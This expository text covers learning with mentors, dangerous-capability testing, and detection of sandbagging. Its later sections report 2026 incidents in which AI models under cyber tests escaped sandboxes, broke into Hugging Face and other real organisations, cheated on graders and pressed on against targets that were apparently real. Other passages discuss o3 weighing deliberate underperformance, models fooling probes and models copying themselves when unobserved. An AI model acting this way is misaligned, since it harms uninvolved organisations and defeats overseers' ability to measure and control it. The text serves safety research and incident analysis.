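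The general bound on the share of rounds with a question falls much more slowly when it takes more numbers to describe an input. With n numbers and T rounds, it falls like T^(−1/(4n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. For n = 1, it reaches one in ten after a million rounds. For n = 10, that takes 10⁴² rounds. The bound may be far from what happens in practice, but it does not guarantee that a system with ten relevant measurements would rarely question its mentor within any practical number of rounds.

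Local generalization also fails when the correct action changes suddenly at a threshold. Suppose a motor must be off whenever a sensor reading falls in one narrow band, and running it then even once is fatal. A learner that rarely asks the mentor will probably never ask about a reading in that band, and it will leave the motor running when one occurs. Plaut and colleagues prove that catastrophe is again almost certain in the worst case, even though the mentor's rule is very simple.

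In their later work on irreversible dynamics, Plaut and colleagues extend the positive result to learners that must also earn reward and whose actions determine what happens next. The learner and the mentor start in the same state but then act separately, so regret includes the reward the learner loses by falling into a trap that the mentor avoids. Regret and the number of questions both grow more slowly than T, even without resets and with infinitely many states. With finitely many states, the learner could simply ask once in each.

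### Declining to act

Liaw and Plaut consider a learner with no mentor. It has a ready-made policy that works well on familiar inputs but unpredictably on others. In each round it can commit (follow that policy) or abstain for a reward of zero. The reward for committing is at most 1 but has no lower limit. The inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and a point called the origin represents the most familiar input, where committing is known to give a positive reward. The reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs.

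Suppose committing yields a payoff of 1 − L‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the input's distance from the origin, and the inputs are so spread out that their average distance is infinite. An algorithm that always commits in the first round then has infinite expected regret before it learns anything. Many standard exploration methods begin this way, by trying every action once.

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a trusted region of radius ln T around the origin and always abstains outside it. It divides the region into small cells and commits in each cell until

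average reward + margin for noise + margin for variation within the cell < 0,

after which it abstains there permanently. Inside the region the learner is therefore bold and gives every cell the benefit of the doubt. With T = 500,000 and L = 1, the radius is about 13, and a single commitment can lose about 12. That loss is small compared with the whole run, which is what "safe" means in this model. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no loss in it is irreparable once T is large enough. A burst tank does not become repairable because the operator had planned a longer run.

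With inputs described by n numbers, expected regret is at most of order

T^((n+1)/(n+2)) (ln T)^(n+1) + T·Pr(‖x‖ ≥ ln T),

leaving out factors for L and the noise. The last term is the reward that the learner may miss by abstaining on unfamiliar inputs. Both terms grow more slowly than T for any fixed distribution.

Simulations compared the cautious algorithm with a standard optimistic method and with always committing or always abstaining. The optimistic method did well when extreme inputs were rare. When they were common and committing to them brought large losses, it did terribly, while the cautious algorithm learned where to commit. With the heavy-tailed inputs in these tests, about 5% of inputs fall outside the trusted region at T = 500,000. If committing would always have earned 1, the learner gives up roughly 24,000 in reward by abstaining on those inputs and never learns that committing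 would have been better.

Caution can't help when every input is unfamiliar. Suppose all inputs lie at distance 1,000 in a run of 1,000 rounds. Committing might earn 1 every round, or it might lose 999 every round. Abstaining throughout forgoes 1,000 in the first case, and a single test loses 999 in the second. No algorithm can guarantee that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, in such a setting.

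### When the mentor or the fallback fails

A mentor may avoid a danger without recognising it. Suppose a cleaner has never mixed bleach with an acidic descaler because the usual routine never calls for both. If a robot proposes the mixture and asks for approval, the cleaner may well agree. If the robot asks the cleaner to take over, the cleaner will follow the routine and no toxic gas will form. Cohen and Hutter make this point against systems in which a mentor watches and intervenes, since people can avoid complicated dangers in their own actions that they would not foresee when watching.

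Delegation avoids this problem while the mentor is acting, but the robot still has to decide what to do afterwards. Mentee might mix the two products itself if it expected that to clean a sink quickly. The pessimistic agent probably wouldn't, because nobody has done it before. But like Ebtekar and Cohen's agent, it would also avoid harmless novelties, such as a new sponge.

A mentor can also face something new. In Plaut and colleagues' model, the mentor has an answer for every input, and the learner's guarantee is only relative to those answers. If the mentor would survive half the time, a learner with almost no regret also survives about half the time. They suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe. A mentor's advice can become outdated too. A guide who crossed a frozen lake in January has not shown that it is safe in March, and a learner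 that knows the place but ignores the date will copy the crossing. For this reason, Cohen and Hutter let their agent's models depend on the whole history, which makes the models intractable.

Abstaining has a similar weakness, because the theorem assumes that abstaining never does harm. Suppose that leaving a reactor's controls alone carries a 1% risk of disaster per minute. Abstaining for 100 minutes then carries a 63% risk, so an action that ended the danger at a one-off risk of 10% would be much safer. If the learner doesn't know either risk, it faces the two-door problem again, and asking a mentor helps only if the answer arrives in time.

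### What the mentor pays

A robot can call for help after a mistake if someone else can repair the damage. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) studies robots that get into states they can't get out of by themselves, such as when an arm pushes an object off its table. Normally a person has to watch throughout training to notice this. The paper's algorithm learns to recognise and avoid such states, and asks for help if the robot enters one. In simulation it needed fewer interventions than existing methods. The person no longer has to watch all the time but still has to pick up the object, so asking for help doesn't work if the object breaks when it falls.

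The other methods pass much of the risk to the mentor, who acts in the situations the learner finds too uncertain. Some of the mentor's knowledge came from theory, models or small-scale tests, but some came from accidents. Liaw and Plaut add that supplying a human supervisor for every deployed system may be impractical as the number of systems grows.

Mentors can still reduce the total harm, because learners can share what one of them discovered without repeating the accident. If 1,000 delivery robots each had to discover the danger of stairs by falling, 1,000 robots would be lost. If one falls and the rest learn from it, only one is lost, and none are lost if an engineer works out the danger beforehand from the robot's weight and the height of the steps. For familiar dangers, then, a mentor can make the conflict between learning and safety very small for each new learner. But a mentor can't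 warn about a danger that nobody has met or worked out, so in that case asking for help only changes who takes the first risk.

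## Testing AI models for dangerous capabilities

A newly trained AI model may be able to do things that no earlier model could, so its developer cannot ask someone who already knows the dangers and has to test the model instead. The most convincing way to find out whether it can do serious harm is to give it nearly everything it would need to cause it.

### What an evaluation claims

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, testers try to establish the most a model could do in a stated setting. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes the result as an upper bound on the model's score on some measure of risk in that setting. The claim must specify the setting because a model that people can use only through its developer's monitored service may be much less dangerous than the same model as a file anyone can download.

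Redwood's example is a model that writes code for a company and might insert backdoors, which are hidden ways into the software. The evaluation has four steps:

1. The developer chooses a measure of risk, such as the number of backdoors the model would insert while in use.
2. It sets tasks that resemble the dangerous activity. Here the model tries to insert backdoors into practice programs while a monitor looks for them.
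3. It elicits the model's best performance. A red team, whose members play the attacker, prompts the model to carry out the most promising attacks.
4. It infers a bound on the original measure from the results, erring on the high side.

Success in a capability test is easier to interpret than failure. If a model breaks into a test network, it can break into at least some networks of that kind. If it doesn't, it may lack the skill, but it may also have lacked a tool or enough time, refused the task, or failed on purpose. A failure puts an upper bound on the model's ability only if the testers have ruled out these other explanations.

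*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) shows from the records of many evaluations that such failures are common. In some evaluations, tool-use errors accounted for more than half of the failed tasks, and adding a missing tool frequently raised performance by over 10%. A scoring bug led one group of evaluators to underestimate a model by 16%. Errors and ambiguities in the tasks lowered one measure of performance by nearly 50% on a benchmark where agents handle airline customers' requests.

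Scores can also be too high, for example when an agent looks up the answers online or alters the scoring code. A developer may hold back a harmless model if its score is too high, or release a dangerous one if its score is too low.

### Why better tests are more dangerous

To get an upper bound on the risk of misuse, Redwood advises testers to use test attackers at least as dangerous as the people who might misuse the model. For instance, a red team of 100 full-time contractors is probably larger and more skilled than the pool of lone terrorists. Testers apply the same reasoning to the model, usually starting by removing its refusals.

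OpenAI reports that its model Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, which try to trick it into giving forbidden help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. These figures measure the safeguard, not how well Astra could attack a network if the safeguard failed. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would need 26 attempts for a 90% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, so the number needed may be much higher. To set an upper bound on what an attacker could do with the model, a tester still assumes that the safeguard fails.

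The model also needs the tools and budget that an attacker would give it. Kirgis and colleagues cite evidence that the performance of hacking agents rises with the logarithm of the amount of text they process, over several orders of magnitude. If so, each tenfold increase in budget within that range improves performance by about as much as the last. A test that stops at $100 per attempt puts an upper limit only on what the model can do for attackers who spend no more than that.

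Finally, the target has to be realistic, because results against a toy network are weak evidence about a real one. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware, in which the model searches for previously unknown flaws. If the model succeeds, the tester has a working attack on a product that people use.

Each of these changes removes an obstacle that a determined attacker would also overcome, but the same obstacles made the test safe. When a compliant model has attack tools and a realistic target, only the containment prevents it from doing damage. That containment is not always enough. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from four companies reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026.

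### The Zero Energy test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for practice attacks. One of its earlier ranges, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

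AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, is the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. AISI published the results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* on 1 December 2026. The range took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The security company SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for models to find, but AISI did not plant one in Zero Energy.

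*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a task in which the model started on a computer that could reach the network but had no login details for it. To succeed, the model had to recover a scrambled copy of the main administrator's password in the research part of the network, which would give it control of the Windows machines there. AISI gave it no guidance beyond this objective and switched off the model's cyber safeguards. Automated protection ran on the company's machines, but no person or AI system responded to alarms.

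| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

One GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models formed and tested hypotheses about the network's defences, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

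Twelve successes in twelve independent runs imply, with 95% confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds on this range at least 78% of the time. Its success rate against real companies is much less clear. Some conditions made the task easier than AISI intended. A mistake in the router's settings let the models disguise outside connections as internal ones and reach protected services without first breaking into the company's outer machines. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' defences because it worked badly in simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Other conditions probably made the task harder, since the network had no employees to deceive and no neglected old machines, and no human expert steered the attack. AISI adds that larger budgets or better software around the models could improve their results.

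The test was still informative enough for the decision it served. Under OpenAI's safety rules, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, among other things, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule this level out. That wording reflects upper-bound reasoning, in which the developer has to show that the model lacks the ability. AISI judged that its results support a Critical rating for both models, and it reached that judgement without attacking a real company.

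Because there were no defenders, Zero Energy cannot show whether a security team would notice an intruder who spends 15 hours in the network. Testers could add simulated defenders without much extra danger, but the result would then depend on how good those defenders were.

### Where control theory fits

Elicitation plays the same role in these tests as excitation does in control. Holding a valve at one setting shows only its static gain, and testing a model without a terminal shows little about how well it can use one. Recording the same inputs for longer doesn't help in either case.

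The comparison fails when testers want to know whether their inputs were rich enough. For a linear system, an engineer can calculate a matrix from the data and check that no direction is missing. Testers can't do this for a language model because nobody has a list of the directions in which its abilities could vary. Instead, they try further methods until the results stop improving. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried three more methods after training a model on hacking tasks, and none added more than four percentage points. That is reasonable evidence that these methods could add little more. It is weaker evidence about methods that nobody tried, just as a flat response below the fuse's threshold is weak evidence about settings above it.

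A model's best method may also be one that no person would think of. Redwood notes that on one research benchmark, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants did. If testers trained such an agent to imitate people, it could perform worse, and they could mistake that performance for the best it can do.

Testers have a large advantage over an engineer with one tank or a robot at the top of the stairs, because they can copy a model, save its state and start again. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in November. That was too short for twelve runs of this length one after another, so it must have run copies side by side. If a copy ruins its test network, the testers can delete both. The "Heaven or Hell" problem disappears, because they can open each door in a separate copy of the building.

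Saving a copy of a model makes a test reversible only if the test's effects stay inside the test environment. Restoring the copy does not make a stolen password secret again or repair a real company's computers, so testers still have to contain the model.

Models are also harder to test than ordinary machines such as valves, which respond the same way in testing and in use. A model's input may contain clues that it is being tested, and a capable model can take them into account. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that doing too well on physics questions would bring a penalty, so it "should intentionally answer incorrectly". Researchers call this deliberate underperformance sandbagging. If a model behaves like a harmless one in every test but differently in use, testers face the identifiability problem described earlier.

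### Can testers detect sandbagging?

Redwood argues that if a model sandbags on only a few tasks, the gap between those scores and its other results may stand out, and if it sandbags on many, ordinary training is likely to remove the behavior. Testers can therefore look for scores that fall below the trend from earlier models, or for unexpectedly poor results on easy tasks.

These checks require testers to know what a normal set of results looks like, which can be difficult. In Irregular's FrontierCyber tests, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones, while GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither model's success rate fell steadily with difficulty, but nothing in these figures suggests that either was holding back. The tasks may rank differently in difficulty for models than for people.

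A stronger approach is to train the model on the dangerous task and reward it for doing well. Control engineers have no equivalent, because they can't train the equipment they test. The method works only if the model also sandbags during training, so that training can remove the behaviour. Redwood gives an example with ten dangerous tasks, five used in training and five in the test. If a model sandbags on only one of them, such as secretly colluding with another model, there is a 50% chance that the task is in the test and training hasn't corrected the sandbagging. The graders must also be able to tell good work from deliberately mediocre work, which becomes difficult once a model is better at the task than they are.

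When Redwood published its essay, it thought models were not yet capable of such targeted sandbagging. The o3 case shows that a model can at least think of the strategy. Kirgis and colleagues also report a case in which o3 considered underperforming and then answered honestly, so a plan to sandbag doesn't always lead to sandbagging.

### Behaviour that waits for a real opportunity

Some dangerous behaviour may be impossible to test safely, even with perfect elicitation. Suppose a model would copy itself to an outside server only if it thought the server was real and nobody would notice. Testers could use a fake server, but the model will behave well if it recognises the fake. With a real server, they would detect the behaviour only once the model had copied itself, which is the harm they wanted to prevent.

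This argument is about what a model would do of its own accord. AISI asked what models could do when told to attack, and a fictional company was good enough for that. The two questions become hard to separate if a model hides its abilities until a real opportunity comes.

The argument's weakest premise is that the model can distinguish a test from real use. If a fake opportunity looks real, the model has to treat it as it would a real one. But convincing fakes may be difficult to build safely. A model with internet access can check whether a company in the test exists. Cutting off that access makes the test safer, but it also gives the model a clue that it is being tested.

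Convincing fake opportunities to misbehave may be useful even when testers learn nothing from them. Suppose a model misbehaves only if it assigns at least a 99% probability to an opportunity being real. If testers stage one indistinguishable fake for every real opportunity, a model with this information should never assign more than 50%, so it never misbehaves. The testers prevent the misbehaviour without learning that the model is disposed to it, and they have to keep staging fakes for as long as people use the model.

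Testers can also look for the skills that a dangerous act requires. The autonomy tests in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* include basic precursor skills, described as "upstream of hazardous capabilities", and simplified versions of self-replication. If a model can't rent a server, for example, it probably can't copy itself to one without help. Precursor tests are a good way to show that a weak model is safe, but a strong model will pass them, and passing doesn't show what it would do with the skills. Testers may also be wrong about which skills are necessary. AISI expected an attacker on Zero Energy to break into the outer machines first, but its own router mistake let the models skip that stage.

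### Gradual scaling

If abilities grow gradually, developers can test a series of models, each slightly stronger than the last, and stop when the results become worrying. This is outward exploration from a safe set, with model strength as the variable, and it depends on the same assumption of smoothness.

Recent evidence is mixed on whether capabilities improve smoothly. On Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which tests complete attacks, the average success rate rose from 27% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% with GPT-6 Astra. On the Zero Energy range, GPT-5.6 Sol had no successes, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. Constantin reports that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

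As a model's skill improves gradually, its chance of finishing a long task can rise suddenly. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, the model must succeed at all of them, and its success at each step is independent of the others. Raising its success rate per step from 90% to 98% raises its chance of finishing from 3% to 52%. Testers get more warning if they count completed steps. Mythos Preview usually failed to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, but it completed an average of 22 steps, a sign that reliable success might not be far away.

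Scoring by steps helps track only a model's ability. Its skill at copying files could grow smoothly from one version to the next while its willingness to copy itself appeared suddenly.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

A small test can also miss rare behaviour. If 1,000 test queries produce no harmful answer, the testers can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.3%. A million similar queries from users could still produce about 3,000 harmful answers.

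Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each query by estimating its elicitation probability, the probability that the model's answer will show the behaviour. A query that fails on one try may have an elicitation probability of one in a million or one in ten. Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −log Q(n) tends to fall as a power of n, so it shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in n.

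Suppose the factor is one half and the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸. The forecast is 10⁻⁴ for the riskiest in 1,000, 10⁻² for the riskiest in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the riskiest in 100,000. The testers would probably not see the behaviour in an ordinary test of 1,000 queries, but they could predict that in a large deployment someone will find a reliable enough way to produce it.

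Jones and colleagues fit this relationship to the ten riskiest queries in a test, then used it to predict the largest probability that a model would give specific harmful information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all their settings for this prediction, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

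Researchers generated 100,000 descriptions of jobs and personalities for an AI assistant and forecast how likely it would be to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions when given the riskiest descriptions. The forecasts were off by about five percentage points on average. The questions described invented situations, though, and a model's answers may differ from what it does when it can act.

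The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adapt to the model and that users find new uses for it. The assumption fails completely for a model that behaves dangerously only when it has a real opportunity. Its elicitation probability could be near zero on every query it recognises as a test, which leaves no pattern to extrapolate.

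### Evidence from inside the model

Two models that give the same answers may reach them in different ways, so looking inside a model can help, just as adding a sensor to a machine can.

The easiest evidence to read is the reasoning that many models write out before they act. When o3 considered underperforming and then answered honestly, evaluators could not have detected this from the final answer alone. Kirgis and colleagues therefore want evaluators to examine complete logs of an agent's inputs, actions and reasoning. Logs can also show whether an ordinary failure came from a lack of skill, a broken tool or a refusal.

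Researchers can also train a probe, a small program that checks a model's internal signals for signs of harmful behaviour. Redwood points out that nobody knows how well a given model should be able to manipulate its own internal signals to fool a probe. A model that hid this skill might therefore arouse no suspicion, and the probe's reassuring readings would be weaker evidence of safety than they seemed.

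### Harmless stand-ins in biology

Biologists who want to know whether AI could help a beginner make a dangerous virus can't ask beginners to make one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which people with minimal laboratory experience instead attempted five tasks that model the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The investigators did not know which participants had help from large language models (LLMs). The few earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work were either short or had no more than about ten participants.

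The models did not make the novices more successful. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the participants' transcripts to find out why. One common explanation is that laboratory work depends on practical knowledge that text can't convey. They found that the models had also frequently given incorrect advice, and that models from 2026 were more accurate. The original result was therefore partly due to weaknesses in models that developers have since improved on. A laboratory trial can take so long that its upper bound is out of date soon after publication.

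Tests on a computer need no laboratory or biological material. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people from fields such as English and philosophy worked through written and multiple-choice tasks over two months. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer computing tasks, usually one each. Such a study can show whether a model helps novices to plan an experiment or analyse a sequence, but not whether they could then carry out the experiment by hand. Its results are therefore less direct evidence of danger than those of a laboratory test.

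### Building the worst version in private

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues at the company tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. It was going to be open-weight, meaning anyone could download and modify it, and OpenAI could not withdraw it afterwards. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

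The researchers began by rewarding gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data. One dataset contained laboratory procedures with errors that another model had inserted for gpt-oss to find. For hacking, they trained it on 264 competition challenges, with access to a terminal and a browser that blocked sites containing the solutions.

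The released version scored zero on a set of long-form questions about making biological threats because it refused to answer them. After fine-tuning, the model scored above the approximate expert baseline of 20%. A tester who tried only the released version would have missed this ability. The fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

Training for hacking made little difference. The model had never refused these tasks even before the training, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. In five simulated networks, every model tested scored zero unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each of the hardest competition challenges to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failed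 attempts on a live system would be hard to hide.

OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even this version did not reach the company's "High" level of danger in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company released the ordinary version but not the adversarially fine-tuned ones.

This test was much more demanding than measuring refusals, but the bound still has gaps. Wallace and colleagues note that their training datasets were fairly small, that their tools were simple, and that most of their biology tests were harmless proxies for the dangerous steps. The bound also depends on the methods available in 2025. Redwood observes that a developer's test attacker probably can't match the whole machine learning research community, which will keep improving its methods after the release. If a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer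 can repeat the test as methods improve and add restrictions if the result changes. Once people have downloaded a model, a later test may show that the release was a mistake, but the developer can't restrict the copies they already have.

### Withholding the details

A successful test can itself be dangerous, because its results may help an attacker. Wallace and colleagues did not release their fine-tuned models and described the training only in general terms. They judged that the benefit of being open about the process outweighed the small amount of help it would give attackers.

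Withholding the details also makes the bound harder to check. Outside researchers can't examine the hostile version of gpt-oss to see whether better training would have made it more dangerous, and they can't tell whether it failed because it lacked skills or because the tests had problems. Kirgis and colleagues recommend using logs to distinguish these causes, and some public leaderboards now release them. Releasing logs is usually harmless for an ordinary programming test, but the full log of a successful attack on a hardened network could serve as instructions for the next attacker. A developer may therefore have to show it only to a few trusted reviewers and ask everyone else to rely on their judgement.

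## When the tests did harm: the 2026 incidents and the response

In the summer of 2026, AI models under test broke into the systems of organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed such cases. Many of the companies' researchers thought there might have been hundreds or thousands of similar escapes.

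Developers have described three cases in enough detail to ask whether the testers could have prevented the harm and still learned what they wanted to know.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. To measure its models' full ability, it had switched off the classifiers that stop its products from carrying out dangerous hacking. The two models also ran without the system prompts and automatic review that OpenAI uses in its products. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and never intended to release.

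The models worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no open internet connection. They could install software only through an internal service. According to OpenAI's technical report, they exploited previously unknown flaws in that service, reached the internet on 8 July and searched for solutions to their tasks. They inferred that the solutions might be on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of its production servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused an account on another service and an application hosted on the cloud platform Modal.

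Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was behind them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July an alert about activity inside OpenAI's network started an investigation, and a day later staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. The two companies realised only then that they were probably investigating the same attack.

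The break-in did not improve the models' scores or add anything to the measurement OpenAI was trying to make. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of the agents had already got the answers they needed by cheating. Many kept attacking because they had read that the grader also checked how an agent had found its answer, but OpenAI's version did not.

The incident showed that the models could attack a real company, Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) treated the attack as evidence that abilities seen in simulations carry over to real systems. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish the details and provide $100 million worth of computing to help build cyber defences.

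### An alert in June

OpenAI had an earlier chance to intervene on 27 June, when a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the company's research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation, in which agents were using the software service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run.

The agents carried on until the service failed on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline the next day, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes it knew about. The company resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents reached the internet a day later.

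The June decision is hard to defend because the responders had evidence that the agents were attacking OpenAI's network instead of their assigned targets. It is easier to understand, since models in a hacking test are supposed to attack things, and an alert about an attack can look like a sign that the test is working.

Stopping the run would probably have caused little delay, since the pause in July lasted about two days. But it might not have prevented the break-in, because the agents found a new route straight after that pause. A pause helps only if someone uses it to find out what went wrong. In late May, an internal team had already seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled the July response did not grasp how significant this was.

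### Anthropic's review of its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted its competitor Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of these runs, which made up three incidents, a model broke into a real organisation's systems. All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated machine and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic had removed the classifiers and monitoring that guard its products to measure what the underlying models could do, but it had kept the models' safety training.

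The testing company Irregular had built the environments. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left them connected. In the most serious incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed within about an hour. The model used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

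Anthropic reached two of the three victims before it published its report, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts, and only after the tests. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 transcripts would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six from the incidents.

In August, while gathering transcripts for the independent evaluator METR, Anthropic found a set that its large review had missed. These contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

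The harm in these four incidents produced no useful information about the models' hacking ability. The models had internet access by mistake, not because anyone had decided it would make the exercises more realistic. The mistake also spoiled the measurements, because breaking into a stranger's website does not show that a model can solve its assigned task.

### Internet access given on purpose

According to OpenAI (2026), AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access in a test that began on 25 July, because it wanted them to find their own tools and work in conditions closer to a human attacker's. It also switched off the cyber classifiers. The agents had to break through three connected simulated environments. The prompt listed the networks they could attack and several systems they could not, but it did not explain how they could use the internet.

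AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, the model registered accounts with outside providers and tried to get around limits on its requests. In the other, it exposed a server containing attack code to the internet, although there is no evidence that anyone connected to it. The other 17 involved another developer's models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions in AISI's testing.

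AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. By contrast, OpenAI's agents had been on the internet for 11 days before the alert that exposed them, and Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident.

Internet access gave AISI a more realistic test, since real attackers can look things up and download software. Some of the risk came with that realism, but the models did not need to take these actions to complete the task. Clear instructions about using the internet would have had almost no downside. A list of approved download sites would have restricted the agents much more, but made the test somewhat less realistic.

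### What each test needed

The harm depended on several features of the tests, and testers needed some of them much more than others.

| Feature of the test | What testers gained from it | What they would have lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers switched off (all three cases) | An estimate of what the models can do if safeguards fail | The upper bound itself |
| Software installation during the test (OpenAI) | Agents that could use ordinary tools | Some realism, if staff had to install everything beforehand |
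| Unplanned internet access (OpenAI and Anthropic) | Nothing they had set out to measure | Nothing |
| Planned internet access (AISI) | Conditions closer to a real attack | Some realism |
| No live monitoring of the models' reasoning (OpenAI) | Lower computing costs | Very little |

The clearest avoidable omission was the lack of monitoring. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many models in training, but it did not do so in these evaluations. It found that its current monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Monitoring does not reduce what a model can do, although a model that notices the monitoring may behave differently.

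Other protections would have interfered more with the test. After the incident, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software can make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. But as with refusals, a test with those protections on could underestimate the danger.

Relaxed safeguards were therefore necessary for the measurement and made the harm possible, but they did not make it inevitable.

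### Engineering, alignment or growing ability

Several explanations of the incidents compete, and each suggests a different remedy.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, blame poor corporate oversight. They object that a United Nations scientific panel treated the Hugging Face breach mainly as a failure of alignment, meaning that the model pursued something other than what its developers wanted. They argue that this makes corporate misbehaviour look like a technical mystery and draws attention away from legal liability. Much of the evidence fits their account, since OpenAI let a run continue after an alert and Anthropic did not check whether its partner's environments were sealed. Anthropic at first described its own incidents in a similar way, as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

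It later changed this judgement, which had relied on what Mythos 5 wrote during its run, where the model repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. Investigators showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run without the surrounding context, and the copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly described the systems as real in only about 1% of its actions.

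The investigators also replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to its attack, and added signs that the target was real. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of replays with these signs, up from about 11% without them. It went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without the added signs. Only an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet always stopped it from taking the original route. These replays began partway through a run, so they may partly measure a tendency to continue what the model had already started, but they are still good evidence that correcting its false belief would not have been enough.

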